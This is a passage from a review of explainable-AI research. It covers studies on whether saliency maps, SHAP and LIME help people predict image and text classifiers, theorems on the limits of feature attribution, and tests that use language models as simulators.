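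| Maps | Wolves: accuracy (%) | Utility | Leaves: accuracy (%) | Utility | Foxes: accuracy (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 1 | 75.2 | 1 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Control | 58.6 | 0.95 | 76.7 | 1.02 | 56.1 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 1.06 | 84.8 | 1.13* | 60.0 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 1.06 | 79.6 | 1.05 | 56.7 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 1.15 | 83.4 | 1.11* | 58.7 | 0.98 |
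| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 1.20* | 85.0 | 1.13* | 55.6 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 1.22* | 82.6 | 1.10 | 55.4 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 1.34* | 82.6 | 1.10 | 53.7 | 0.90 |

The control maps never helped significantly, so extra attention does not explain the gains. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But people with control maps did slightly better than people without maps on the leaves, and only three or four points worse on the other two tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

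### Wolves in the snow

The wolf classifier was a copy of one that Ribeiro and colleagues built in 2016 to show how explanations can expose a bad model. It decided by the background, snow or grass, and largely ignored the animal. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the classifier, while Colin and colleagues asked people to predict its output and balanced the images so that it was right on half of them.

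Grad-CAM (p < .001), occlusion (p = .01) and SmoothGrad (p = .034) all beat the baseline after correction for multiple comparisons between groups. With Grad-CAM, people were already right 77.6% of the time after five examples.

This is close to an ideal case for a saliency map. A single rule covers almost every image, and a map that highlights the ground instead of the dog makes that rule easy to spot. Someone who notices the snow after seeing a few maps can then predict the classifier's output without doing arithmetic or remembering anything else. Maps seemed to make Shen and Huang's workers worse at guessing which wrong label a classifier had given to photographs whose backgrounds misled it, but those photographs had no single rule that workers could carry over from one to the next.

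### Leaves that look the same to most people

The leaf classifier separated two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. Colin and colleagues chose families whose leaves people could not tell apart by shape, so that participants would have to rely on details such as the veins and the edge. The plain gradient (p = .004), SmoothGrad (p = .007) and integrated gradients (p = .03) beat the baseline.

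Grad-CAM and occlusion did not produce a significant gain on the leaves, but they were only about two points behind the plain gradient, so the experiment gives no reason to think that they are worse for that task. It also gives no reason to accept the researchers' view that SmoothGrad is the most useful of the six methods. SmoothGrad was the only one with a significant gain on both tasks, but Grad-CAM was 8.5 points better than SmoothGrad on the wolves and 2.4 points worse on the leaves.

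Colin and colleagues did not control for prior knowledge on this task because they did not expect participants to know any botany. That seems reasonable, but if the classifier was usually right, a map that drew attention to the veins could have taught participants how the two families really differ. They may then have predicted the classifier well just by recognising the leaves, without learning anything specific to the classifier. This differs from the wolf task, where learning to recognise wolves did not help.

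### Foxes

For the third task, Colin and colleagues used ResNet50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, kit fox and red fox. They picked this pair because the network often confuses the two, which gave them enough mistakes to balance the images. They expected saliency maps to have trouble on this task because Shen and Huang had found them unhelpful on ImageNet.

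No group differed significantly from the others. People without maps were right 59.9% of the time, and the six groups with maps averaged 56.7%. Lack of effort does not seem to explain this result, at least for Grad-CAM, because people with its maps took 269 seconds on average, compared with 169 seconds in the wolf task.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the wolf task with new participants, whose individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 18 points. If the fox scores varied as much, the comparison of any one method with the baseline has a margin of error of about nine points, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain from a particular map. For the six methods together, the margin is about seven points, and an average gain of more than about four points is unlikely.

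### What the wolves change

Saliency maps help people predict image classifiers in at least some cases. The gain for the wolves is far larger than chance would explain, and people were tested without the maps in view, a condition under which many explanations have failed.

But the researchers chose all three tasks deliberately. They gave the wolf classifier a bias that a map could reveal, and picked leaves that people would struggle to sort unaided and foxes that the network often gets wrong. Success on two of the three tasks therefore doesn't show how often maps help in general. The network that Alqaraawi and colleagues used for cats and horses seems to have had no single obvious cue like snow. Maps may be very good at exposing a crude shortcut but of little use for a classifier that combines many ordinary features.

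The maps failed on the fox task, even though the same protocol had made them look good elsewhere. Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the failure. The maps might be unfaithful, too complicated to read, or missing a kind of information that people needed.

### Faithful maps and useful maps

Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with a test called Deletion, which works like Nguyen's word-deletion test but removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important. If the map is faithful, the classifier's score should drop sharply early on.

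The maps for foxes were no less faithful by this measure than the others. On the wolves and leaves, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful, and the overall relation between faithfulness and Utility was weak and possibly negative. Two other automatic measures were no better at predicting Utility. The researchers conclude that making maps more faithful does not make them more useful, and may even make them less so.

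The last part goes too far, because the automatic scores may be poor measures of faithfulness. Removing pixels produces images unlike the training images, so the network's output may change because of the damage rather than the missing content. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results depend on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the true one. According to a review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), different measures usually rank different methods as best. Poppi and colleagues built a deliberately absurd map, Fake-CAM, that outscored the leading methods on existing measures.

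So the weak correlation is good evidence that a high Deletion score does not identify a useful map. Faithfulness itself may still matter, since the control maps, which had nothing to do with the classifier, were useless.

Kares and colleagues compared people and automatic measures more systematically in 2025. Their participants judged whether the network would classify single photographs correctly and estimated what percentage of each class it got right. They did not predict which label it would give an image.

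People with Grad-CAM maps were off by 18.1 points on average, significantly less than those with guided backpropagation (20.3) or LIME (21.3). Yet guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven automatic measures, and Grad-CAM on only two. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from the display, since its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photographs were faint and guided backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them.

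Kares and colleagues then checked whether people's estimates were better for classes whose maps scored well. They ran 21 checks, one for each combination of seven measures and three kinds of map, and 12 were significant. Better scores went with better estimates in five of these and with worse estimates in the other seven. Among the measures of faithfulness, better Deletion scores went with better estimates for LIME and guided backpropagation. Better scores on Insertion, which adds the important pixels back instead of removing them, went with worse estimates for LIME.

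These mixed results may be partly an artefact, because there were only 12 classes and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes. If the network is very accurate on a few classes and people tend to guess high, their estimates for those classes will be good whatever the maps look like, and any measure that happens to be high or low for the same classes will appear to matter. The results do not support using automatic scores in place of people, but they are too weak to show that better scores do harm.

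Other comparisons also find a gap, though they measure people's responses differently. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) found that people's ratings of explanations were unrelated to ROAD, a faithfulness test that tries to keep the altered images realistic. Müller lists two experiments in which people classified scenes from the parts a map selected. Their success partly diverged from the automatic scores.

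### Are the maps too complicated?

A faithful map might still be too complex to read. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from its size as a JPEG file, since simpler images compress to smaller files. On the wolf task, the simplest maps were the most useful. On the leaf task there was no clear pattern. The fox maps were not noticeably more complex than the rest, so complexity cannot explain why they failed.

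Even for the wolves, simplicity may not explain the result. Grad-CAM's maps are simple because they stretch a coarse grid over the photograph, and the resulting blobs are well suited to marking a large area of snow. The plain gradient marks the same area with scattered dots, which could just as well mean that the network relies on many small details.

Colin and colleagues suggest in an appendix that coarse maps suit coarse features such as a background, and fine maps suit fine features such as the veins of a leaf. This would explain why the plain gradient was one of the two worst methods for wolves and one of the best for leaves. The evidence from wolves is convincing, since Grad-CAM led the plain gradient by 17 points, but the difference for leaves was only about two points, well within the margin of error.

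### "Where" without "what"

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a saliency map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A map that highlights a fox's ears does not reveal whether the network responds to their size, shape or colour. People can infer this themselves if the ears of the two species look different, but if the ears look alike, knowing that the network uses them doesn't help much.

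Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, make the same argument with a network that estimates people's ages. The maps highlight the eyes for a young child, an adult of about thirty and a person over sixty. According to their analysis, the network responded to large irises in the child, to the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows in the adult, and to wrinkles in the oldest person. Someone who saw only the maps would learn that the eyes matter, but not what about them leads to each age estimate. Achtibat and colleagues also found that maps for a bird classifier almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species.

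To test the hypothesis, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method marked as most important and compared the patches from one class with those from the other. Their similarity score was 1 minus LPIPS, a measure that approximates how different two images look to people. If the hypothesis is right, maps should help less when the patches from the two classes look more alike.

That is what they found. The table summarises their scores, with correlations calculated from the published figures.

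| Task | Similarity of patches, range over six methods | Average similarity | Average Utility | Correlation of similarity and Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 0.241 to 0.309 | 0.286 | 1.17 | −0.97 |
| Leaves | 0.277 to 0.440 | 0.343 | 1.10 | −0.62 |
| Foxes | 0.378 to 0.410 | 0.386 | 0.95 | −0.31 |
| All 18 points | 0.241 to 0.440 | 0.338 | 1.07 | −0.75 |

### Eighteen points from three tasks

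The correlation of −0.75 is weaker evidence than 18 points would normally provide, because the points are six methods on each of three tasks, and more than three quarters of the shared variation comes from differences between the tasks. The fox task has similar patches and low Utility, the wolf task has dissimilar patches and high Utility, and the leaf task is in between. The sample size for explaining why maps work on some tasks and fail on others is therefore closer to three than to 18, and with three points even a correlation of 0.99 would not be significant.

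Any property that ranks the three tasks in this order would fit equally well, and a property picked at random would do so one time in six. For example, the wolf classifier followed one rule, while the fox classifier probably did not. The fox images also included many mistakes by a generally good network, and such mistakes may depend on so many small details that no explanation based on a few examples could make them predictable. If so, the fox task was too hard for reasons unrelated to the maps.

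The within-task correlations avoid this problem because the classifier and images stay the same. The leaves correlation means little, since the methods' Utility scores are too close together to rank reliably. The fox correlation is weak, and there was hardly any variation to explain.

The remaining case is the wolves, where the correlation is almost perfect, but it may depend more on where the maps point than on what they show there. A map that isolates the background highlights snow in one class and grass in the other, which look very different, whereas a map that spreads over the animals highlights grey fur in both. Similar patches would then suggest that the map pointed to the wrong place, which is a problem of faithfulness, or at least of clarity.

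The leaves also provide a counterexample to Colin and colleagues' suggestion that maps stop being useful once the similarity passes a certain threshold. The patches from integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on the leaves, higher than for any method on the foxes, but those maps still raised accuracy by eight points, a significant gain.

The hypothesis is still plausible, since it describes a real gap in what the maps show. Testing it would require many more pairs of classes, ideally pairs that differ in how similar their two classes look and in little else.

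### Giving people the "what"

A more direct test is to add the missing information and see whether people do better. Qi and colleagues ran a similar experiment, included in Müller's review, in which people had to group difficult images of birds or cancer cells the way a network did. Several maps, each for a different feature, helped them, but a single map did not.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested their method, *CRAFT*, on the same three tasks that Colin and colleagues used. The two researchers who led the earlier experiment also worked on this one. CRAFT looks for recurring patterns in a network's internal activity, called concepts, and ranks them by how much altering them changes the output. It illustrates each concept with pieces cut from photographs, such as the blade and the engine for the class "chain saw". A separate heat map shows where the concept appears in a given image.

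| Explanation | Wolves: Utility | Leaves: Utility | Foxes: Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For wolves, people with the full version were right 94.5% of the time, 12 points more than with Grad-CAM. People did little better with the concepts alone than with Grad-CAM, so the benefit seems to come from combining both kinds of information.

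On the foxes, however, people with CRAFT were right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the group without explanations. The "where" and "what" hypothesis was meant to explain the failure on foxes, but supplying the "what" did not fix it. On the leaves, where fine details also matter, CRAFT improved on the best saliency map by about one point, and its large gain came on the task where maps had already worked well.

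This does not refute the hypothesis. CRAFT may have found the wrong concepts for foxes, or people may have been unable to see the difference between two sets of cropped fox ears. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to name. Their groups were also small, with 22 to 32 people, and they reused the earlier experiment's results for the group without explanations. But the fox result does count against the simple version of the hypothesis, that people fail only because nobody has told them what the network detects.

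Geng and colleagues repeated the protocol with 465 people, including a new group without explanations for each task. They did not reproduce CRAFT's success on the wolves, finding a Utility of only 0.89. They showed CRAFT's concepts as boxes on the photographs to match the other methods in their experiment, which may have removed much of what made CRAFT informative. Their own method draws boxes around regions that switch off an important internal feature when blurred. It reached a Utility of 1.25 on the wolves, a significant improvement on no explanation (p = .03).

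The leaf images were no longer available, so Geng and colleagues replaced them with otters and beavers. On the foxes, no explanation beat the baseline, and their own method came closest with a Utility of 0.98. This may not be a second failure on foxes, because people without explanations were already right about 86% of the time, compared with 60% in the original experiment. The images must have been much easier to predict, perhaps because the classifier was right on most of them. With a baseline that high, the highest possible Utility is 1.17, and people who recognise the fox may have little left to learn from an explanation.

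## Missing information or misread scores

Feature scores may fail to help people predict new outputs because the scores lack the necessary information, or because people fail to extract it. Only a different explanation would help if the information is missing, but better displays or some training might be enough if people misread the scores. Results from human participants can't separate the two causes, because either would leave accuracy close to the baseline. Researchers can study missing information without human participants, by mathematical proof or by giving the scores to software.

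### A score that fits opposite models

A loan applicant might want to know whether a model's output will rise or fall if one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that without further assumptions, SHAP values and integrated gradients cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing.

The proof applies to every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, another name for local accuracy. The scores $\phi_j$ for an input $x$ sum to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs $X$:

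$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

The second is linearity, which concerns models that simply add up a separate function $f_j$ of each feature. For these models, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Combining the two properties gives the score of any feature in such a model:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,f_j(X_j)$$

The score compares the function's value for this applicant with its average over the baseline. The applicant wants to know whether the function is rising or falling at their own value, but the score does not depend on that.

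Suppose a lender's model uses only age, and the baseline is a 20-year-old with an approval probability of 0.2. A 50-year-old applicant gets 0.6, so age has a score of 0.4. If the probability rises steadily with age, it will be about 0.67 at 55. If it instead peaks at 0.8 at age 40 and then falls in a straight line, it will be 0.5 at 55. The applicant's output and score are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether getting older would raise or lower the probability.

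The two income models discussed earlier also had identical Shapley values, but one of them contained an interaction. Here there is only one feature, so different models can have identical Shapley values even without interactions.

A feature that matters can even get a score of zero, if the function dips and then returns to its baseline value exactly at the applicant's age. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a published analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, although such values do not establish this.

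### The general proof

The theorem needs two further assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the applicant is asking about. Second, for any behaviour near the input, the class of possible models must include models that behave that way there and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

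The proof then takes three steps:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input and any score. Some model in the class has both, because bending the function far from the input changes the baseline average, and with it the score, without affecting the behaviour nearby.
2. Choose two opposite behaviours, such as rising and falling, and build a model for each with the same scores.
3. Consider any rule for deciding between "rising" and "falling" from the scores alone. The scores are identical, so the rule must answer "falling" with the same probability $t$ for both models. It is right about the rising model with probability $1-t$ and about the falling one with probability $t$.

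These two probabilities add up to 1, which leads to the theorem:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right across all the models that rise, and sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right across all those that fall. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the scores can raise one above 0.5 without lowering the other below it.

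### How far the theorem reaches

This is a worst-case result, so a rule that worked for nearly every real classifier would still fail if it went wrong on a few strange ones. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a family of simple random curves. The sign of the score gave the wrong direction for these curves between 25% and 50% of the time, so it was still right more often than not.

They also tested real networks, trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded whether the output tended to rise, and checked whether the scores predicted this. In a second task, they used the scores to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better. No method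 did well on images, but each feature there was a single pixel, and people don't use heat maps to learn what one pixel does.

The theorem applies to only some of the questions in the human experiments. It concerns changes close to an input, whereas completeness makes the output for the input itself easy to work out. It also concerns one set of scores read in isolation, but participants usually saw several explained examples and knew something about the subject. It requires features with more than a few possible values, so it does not cover a word that is either present or absent. It also does not cover LIME, whose weights need not sum to the output. For a linear model, such as the one for apartment prices, most methods recover the model's behaviour correctly.

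Within these limits, the theorem strongly supports the view that information is missing. It applies most directly when someone sees the SHAP values for one record and has to predict the effect of changing a numerical column such as age or working hours.

Querying the model directly avoids the problem. For a reasonably smooth model with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms. That is practical for a computer but not for a person studying examples.

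### Furniture prices

Chen and colleagues asked people and software almost the same question. Participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture, usually with an importance score for each measurement, and had to say whether the price would rise if the length increased. Every item had its own pricing model, so participants couldn't learn the answers by memorising one model. In each model, the effect of length reversed at a turning point, much like in the age example.

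Each group had 20 crowd workers, who practised on 15 items with feedback and then answered 15 more without it. The software was a small neural network that received the same information. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Scores shown | Software, 4 training examples (%) | Software, 1,000 training examples (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |
| SHAP | 56.3 | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
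| LIME | 92.9 | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |

The results support a different explanation for each method. SHAP values hardly helped the software, even after 1,000 examples, so people had little to extract. LIME's weights contained the answer in a form simple enough to learn from four examples, presumably the rule that the price rises if length has a positive weight. People with LIME did significantly better than the other groups but still got almost a third of the answers wrong.

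That average probably combines participants who found the rule with participants who guessed. If eight of the 20 had found it and the rest had guessed, the average would be 70% and the standard deviation of individual scores would be about 26 points. The actual standard deviation was 28 points, far more than the roughly 13 expected if everyone had guessed. Chen and colleagues also think that many participants, but not all, learned how to use the weights.

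Different instructions might have changed this. In pilot studies, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive score meant that the measurement contributed to a high price. Many took this to mean that increasing the length would raise the price, so the researchers removed this sentence from the instructions to avoid suggesting a strategy. The participants' reading was probably the correct rule for LIME, but for SHAP it is the false inference that Bilodeau and colleagues warn about. Keeping the sentence could therefore have helped the LIME group and misled the SHAP group.

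The test was artificial. Chen and colleagues chose simple curved pricing functions so that they would know the correct answer for every item, and they used only two measurements because pilot participants struggled with three or more. The test shows that both explanations can be true, but not how often either applies to ordinary classifiers.

In another of their tests, SHAP did better than LIME, reversing the earlier ranking. The task was to detect whether the ages of some high earners in a model's training data had been replaced with the average age. Software could do this 63% of the time from the SHAP values for one record, 84% from ten and almost always from 100. With LIME it reached only 76%, even from 1,000 records. People who saw plots of the scores for 1,000 records were right 67% of the time with SHAP and 48% with LIME.

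Scores can thus contain the information needed to answer one question but not another. The answer may also be available only from many explanations together, which is a problem for anyone who sees only a few. Here too, people with SHAP extracted much less information than the software did.

### Software that saw the answer

Chen and colleagues' forward simulation results on the Adult income records seem to be stronger evidence that people misuse good information. With LIME, the software was correct up to 100% of the time, compared with about 82% for the students in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

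| Information shown with each record | Accuracy after 16 training records (%) | Accuracy after 1,000 training records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 88.7 |
| LIME weights only | 86.3 | 96.3 |
| LIME, full display | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| SHAP | 94.5 | 99.3 |

However, the software had the explanation for each record whose output it was predicting. Both SHAP values and the full LIME display reveal that output, so these figures mostly measure leakage.

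The weights-only version removes LIME's estimate but still leaks information about it, because the weights belong to the record in question and add up to the estimate minus the starting point. After 16 records, the number Hase and Bansal's students studied, the weights raised accuracy by four points. The published margin of error was 5.5 points, so the gain is uncertain even with the leak.

The students had no such help in their forward test, and their 82% also includes counterfactual questions, so the gap between 82% and 100% does not show that they missed a rule they could have learned.

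A comparable test would train software on a few records with explanations and then test it on records without them. According to Chen and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues had already given explanations to software only during training, but did not try to reproduce the conditions of a human experiment.

### Long words and strong words

There is direct evidence that people misread scores, at least slightly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), 50 crowd workers each looked at 150 sentences from reviews, with the words highlighted in shades of red. The workers were told that the shades showed how much each word had influenced a model, and they rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7. But the shades were random, so a word's score had no systematic connection with its length or meaning.

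If people had read only the colour, nothing else would have affected their ratings. Schuff and colleagues analysed 7,442 ratings with a statistical model that fits a separate curve for each property of a word or sentence and allows for differences between participants. Several properties mattered besides colour:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
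- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour.
- A word's rating depended on how its colour ranked among the other words in the sentence.
- Ratings rose over the course of the session.

Some comments show people rating what seemed important to them instead of what was important to the model. One worker gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they saw no reason for it to be important.

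The effect of word length appeared again in a German study with 25 people and in a third study with 60 people, which used real scores from integrated gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it on Wikipedia texts with both random scores and SHAP values, so the effect is well established. The effect of emotional meaning is less certain because it was not significant with integrated gradients.

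But colour influenced ratings far more than these distortions did, and people mostly understood which words the display marked as important. Showing the scores as bars above the words removed the effect of word length, though not most of the other effects. If such misreading were the main obstacle to predicting a classifier's output, bar charts should help a lot, but Schuff and colleagues did not ask anyone to make predictions. Slightly overrating long words seems unlikely to cancel out a large benefit from the explanations.

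### Comparing the map with one's own

A more serious misreading would be to see the highlighted region correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a formula for how people draw conclusions from saliency maps. It assumes that before seeing a map, people expect the model to choose the label they would choose themselves. After seeing the map, they imagine which part of the picture they would have marked to justify each possible label, and favour the label whose imagined map looks most like the real one.

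For a picture $x$ with a map $e$, the probability that a person expects the model to choose label $c$ is

$$P(c \mid e,x) = \frac{p(e \mid c,x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c',x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. $P(c \mid x)$ is the expectation without a map, and $p(e \mid c,x)$ measures how well the map fits the label:

$$p(e \mid c,x) = \lambda\exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}_c)\big]$$

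Here $\text{sim}_c$ is the similarity between the real map and the one the person would have drawn for $c$. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly similarity affects belief. With two labels $a$ and $b$, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{P(a \mid e,x)}{P(b \mid e,x)} = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)}\;e^{\lambda(\text{sim}_a-\text{sim}_b)}$$

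Suppose a picture contains a toaster and a quill, and people at first think the model is 70% likely to answer "toaster" and 30% likely to answer "quill". The map highlights the quill and has a similarity of 0.8 to the map people would draw for "quill" and 0.3 to the one they would draw for "toaster". If $\lambda$ is 4, the odds in favour of "quill" rise by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and its probability goes from 30% to 76%.

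If people would draw the same map for both labels, the exponent is zero and seeing the real map does not change their prediction. This is roughly the case with two kinds of fox, where a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. The theory therefore predicts that some maps will be useless however carefully people read them.

### Testing the formula

Yang, Folke and Shafto used 89 photographs, of which the network ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants chose which of two labels the network had given. Of them, 41 saw no maps, and their answers provided the initial expectations, while 46 saw a map of each photograph. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew the regions they considered important for one label or the other.

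Without maps, people expected the network to choose the correct label 73% of the time. Maps made their predictions 14 points more accurate when the network was wrong and about three points less accurate when it was right. The average gain was eight points because the network misclassified two thirds of the photographs. If it had been right more than about 82% of the time, the same effects would have made predictions less accurate on average. Maps made predictions less accurate on 33 of the 89 photographs.

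The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's accuracy across the photographs. This overstates the evidence for the part of the formula that compares maps, because the formula starts from the control group's answers. Those answers alone would probably predict much of the variation, since people do well when the network is right and badly when it is wrong. The full formula predicted responses to unseen photographs more accurately than the control group's answers did (p = .006), which is better evidence. It also beat a version that measured similarity less naturally, by adding up differences between pixels (p = .02).

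People saw the map of the photograph they were predicting, so the theory is essentially about how they infer an output that the map partly reveals. It doesn't explain how they learn from some pictures and apply the lesson to others. But its first part, that people expect the model to agree with them, should apply to both kinds of test.

The theory also blurs the line between missing and misread information. Comparing a map with one's own is sensible if the model uses roughly the evidence a person would. If it uses other evidence, the comparison can point to the wrong label. For example, the highlighted word "quentin" misled Nguyen's workers, who made a reasonable inference but did not know that the network treated the name as praise.

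### Whether readers need intuitions

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that explanations cannot work without human intuitions about the task. Their argument concerns a different goal, so it does not conflict with the idea that people's own opinions get in the way.

They distinguish between understanding the true answer, the model's answer and when the model is wrong. Their first theorem is that an explanation can help people predict the model's answer even if they have no intuitions about the task. Their second is that once people have seen the model's answer, they cannot learn anything more about the truth or the model's mistakes from an explanation that depends only on the model, unless they have some knowledge of their own.

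Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball" whenever the model answers "sports", the alien can learn to predict that answer. But unlike a human editor, it cannot judge whether the model is right or notice when the model relies on an irrelevant word, because it does not know what the words mean.

So intuitions are not strictly necessary for forward simulation, and the alien may even have an advantage. It would not assume that the model shares its judgments, and it would have no reason to read "quentin" as neutral. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, because it assumes that people use all the available information rationally, and the furniture test shows that they often don't.

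Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used two features, age and education, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants saw an invented model's answer and which feature it had supposedly relied on. They agreed with the model 54% of the time when the features had their real names. Agreement rose to 71% when the features were called "feature A" and "feature B", apparently because people had little basis for disagreeing.

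The other results come from 70 people who believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. Their agreement with the model depended far more on whether it gave the answer they would expect than on its explanation. They agreed 91% of the time when it gave that answer and highlighted education, and 84% of the time when it gave the same answer but highlighted age. When it gave the opposite answer, they agreed only 22% to 25% of the time.

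The experiment is consistent with the idea that people judge a model largely by what they would have answered themselves. However, it tested whether participants agreed with an answer they could see rather than whether they could predict a hidden one, and the researchers say it does not directly validate their theorems.

### Applying this to the earlier experiments

The evidence that information is missing is strongest for SHAP values in counterfactual questions about numerical features, where it comes from a proof, tests on real networks and the furniture experiment. Saliency maps of similar-looking classes plausibly lack necessary information too, although nobody has shown that the maps in the fox experiment did.

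The furniture test with LIME is the clearest case of people missing available information. The network that learned to predict a question-answering model's failures from Grad-CAM maps is weaker evidence, because it had far more training examples than the workers.

The hotel reviews are a mixture of both. The logistic regression's weights contained real information about new reviews, but workers saw only some of the weights and had to remember them. A program trained on the workers' 20 training reviews and tested on the same new reviews would show how much they could have learned. If the program did no better than the workers, clearer highlights or better memory would not have helped them much.

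## Language models in place of human participants

A program trained on the same material as human participants can show how much there was to learn from it. Some researchers use programs instead of participants. Human experiments are expensive, and few people will study more than a few dozen explanations. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) noted in *Evaluating Explanations* that Hase and Bansal's students had learned from only 16 or 32 examples, while software can learn from thousands. They also thought that people's preconceptions might make them worse at imitating a model.

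Language models have made such tests cheap. For *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 versions of a simulation test on GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Each version had 20 predictions, for a total of about 490,000, compared with 2,166 responses in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

### Training a student model

In an earlier form of the test, Pruthi and colleagues trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", a BERT classifier of film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. The student learned from reviews, the teacher's outputs and, in most conditions, highlights on the 10% of words that an attribution method scored highest. It then predicted the teacher's outputs for new reviews without highlights.

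With 1,000 training reviews, a BERT student matched the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews without explanations, 91.3% with LIME and 92.6% with integrated gradients. Agreement was highest, at 93.9%, with the teacher's own attention weights. The automatic test used ordinary reviews, and the teacher was right about nearly all of them, so most of this agreement must come from recognising whether a review is favourable.

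As a check, Pruthi and colleagues tried fake explanations, which highlighted the first tenth of a review if the output was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. They conclude that these did not help, but with 4,000 training reviews, a simpler student network improved from 71.1% to 77.4% with the fake highlights, slightly more than with LIME (77.1%). Some of the gains may come from the extra training task of predicting highlights, whatever the highlights contain.

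They also had 30 crowd workers study 40 explained reviews and predict the teacher's outputs for 20 others, half of which the teacher had got wrong. Workers were right 68% of the time after studying LIME explanations, 69% after attention weights and 75% after random highlights. With only ten people per group, none of the differences was significant, so the test could neither confirm nor refute the ranking from the student models.

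This work's human test does not support the claim that automated simulatability "correlates strongly with human studies", although *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) cites the work as evidence for it.

### Putting the test in a prompt

A large language model can take the test without any training. In Poché and colleagues' version, the prompt first describes the classification task, sometimes with a global explanation of the classifier. It then gives 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some conditions, an explanation of each output. The language model predicts the outputs for 20 new texts, which come without explanations. Researchers call a language model in this role a simulator.

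Poché and colleagues tested concept explanations, like those from CRAFT, instead of feature scores. They described each concept in words, for instance by listing the words that activate it most. When the prompt gave the real class names, explanations made no significant difference, and they suspected that GPT-4o-mini was not using the explanations. They therefore also ran the test with names such as "surgeon" replaced by labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then clearly helped.

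Poché and a largely different group re-examined the method in September 2026. Their *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* adds feature attributions and written explanations, and uses six datasets and four other simulators, but no human participants.

They compared ten attribution methods with Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator. LIME scored highest, but its average lead over the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, and none of the differences between methods was significant. Adding LIME explanations to the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy slightly but significantly. It made no significant difference with Gemma-4-12B or Phi-4, and it significantly lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B.

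### Solving the task instead of simulating the classifier

The small gains could mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the simulators did not use it. The same question arises with people, but with language models the researchers could remove almost everything from the prompt and test how well the simulators still performed.

Simulators that received only the task description and the class names often scored above 0.7. They had seen no examples, outputs or explanations. The test items were balanced by correctness, so always giving the true label would have scored 0.5. If $a$ is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that a simulator reproduces, and $b$ is the share of its mistakes, then

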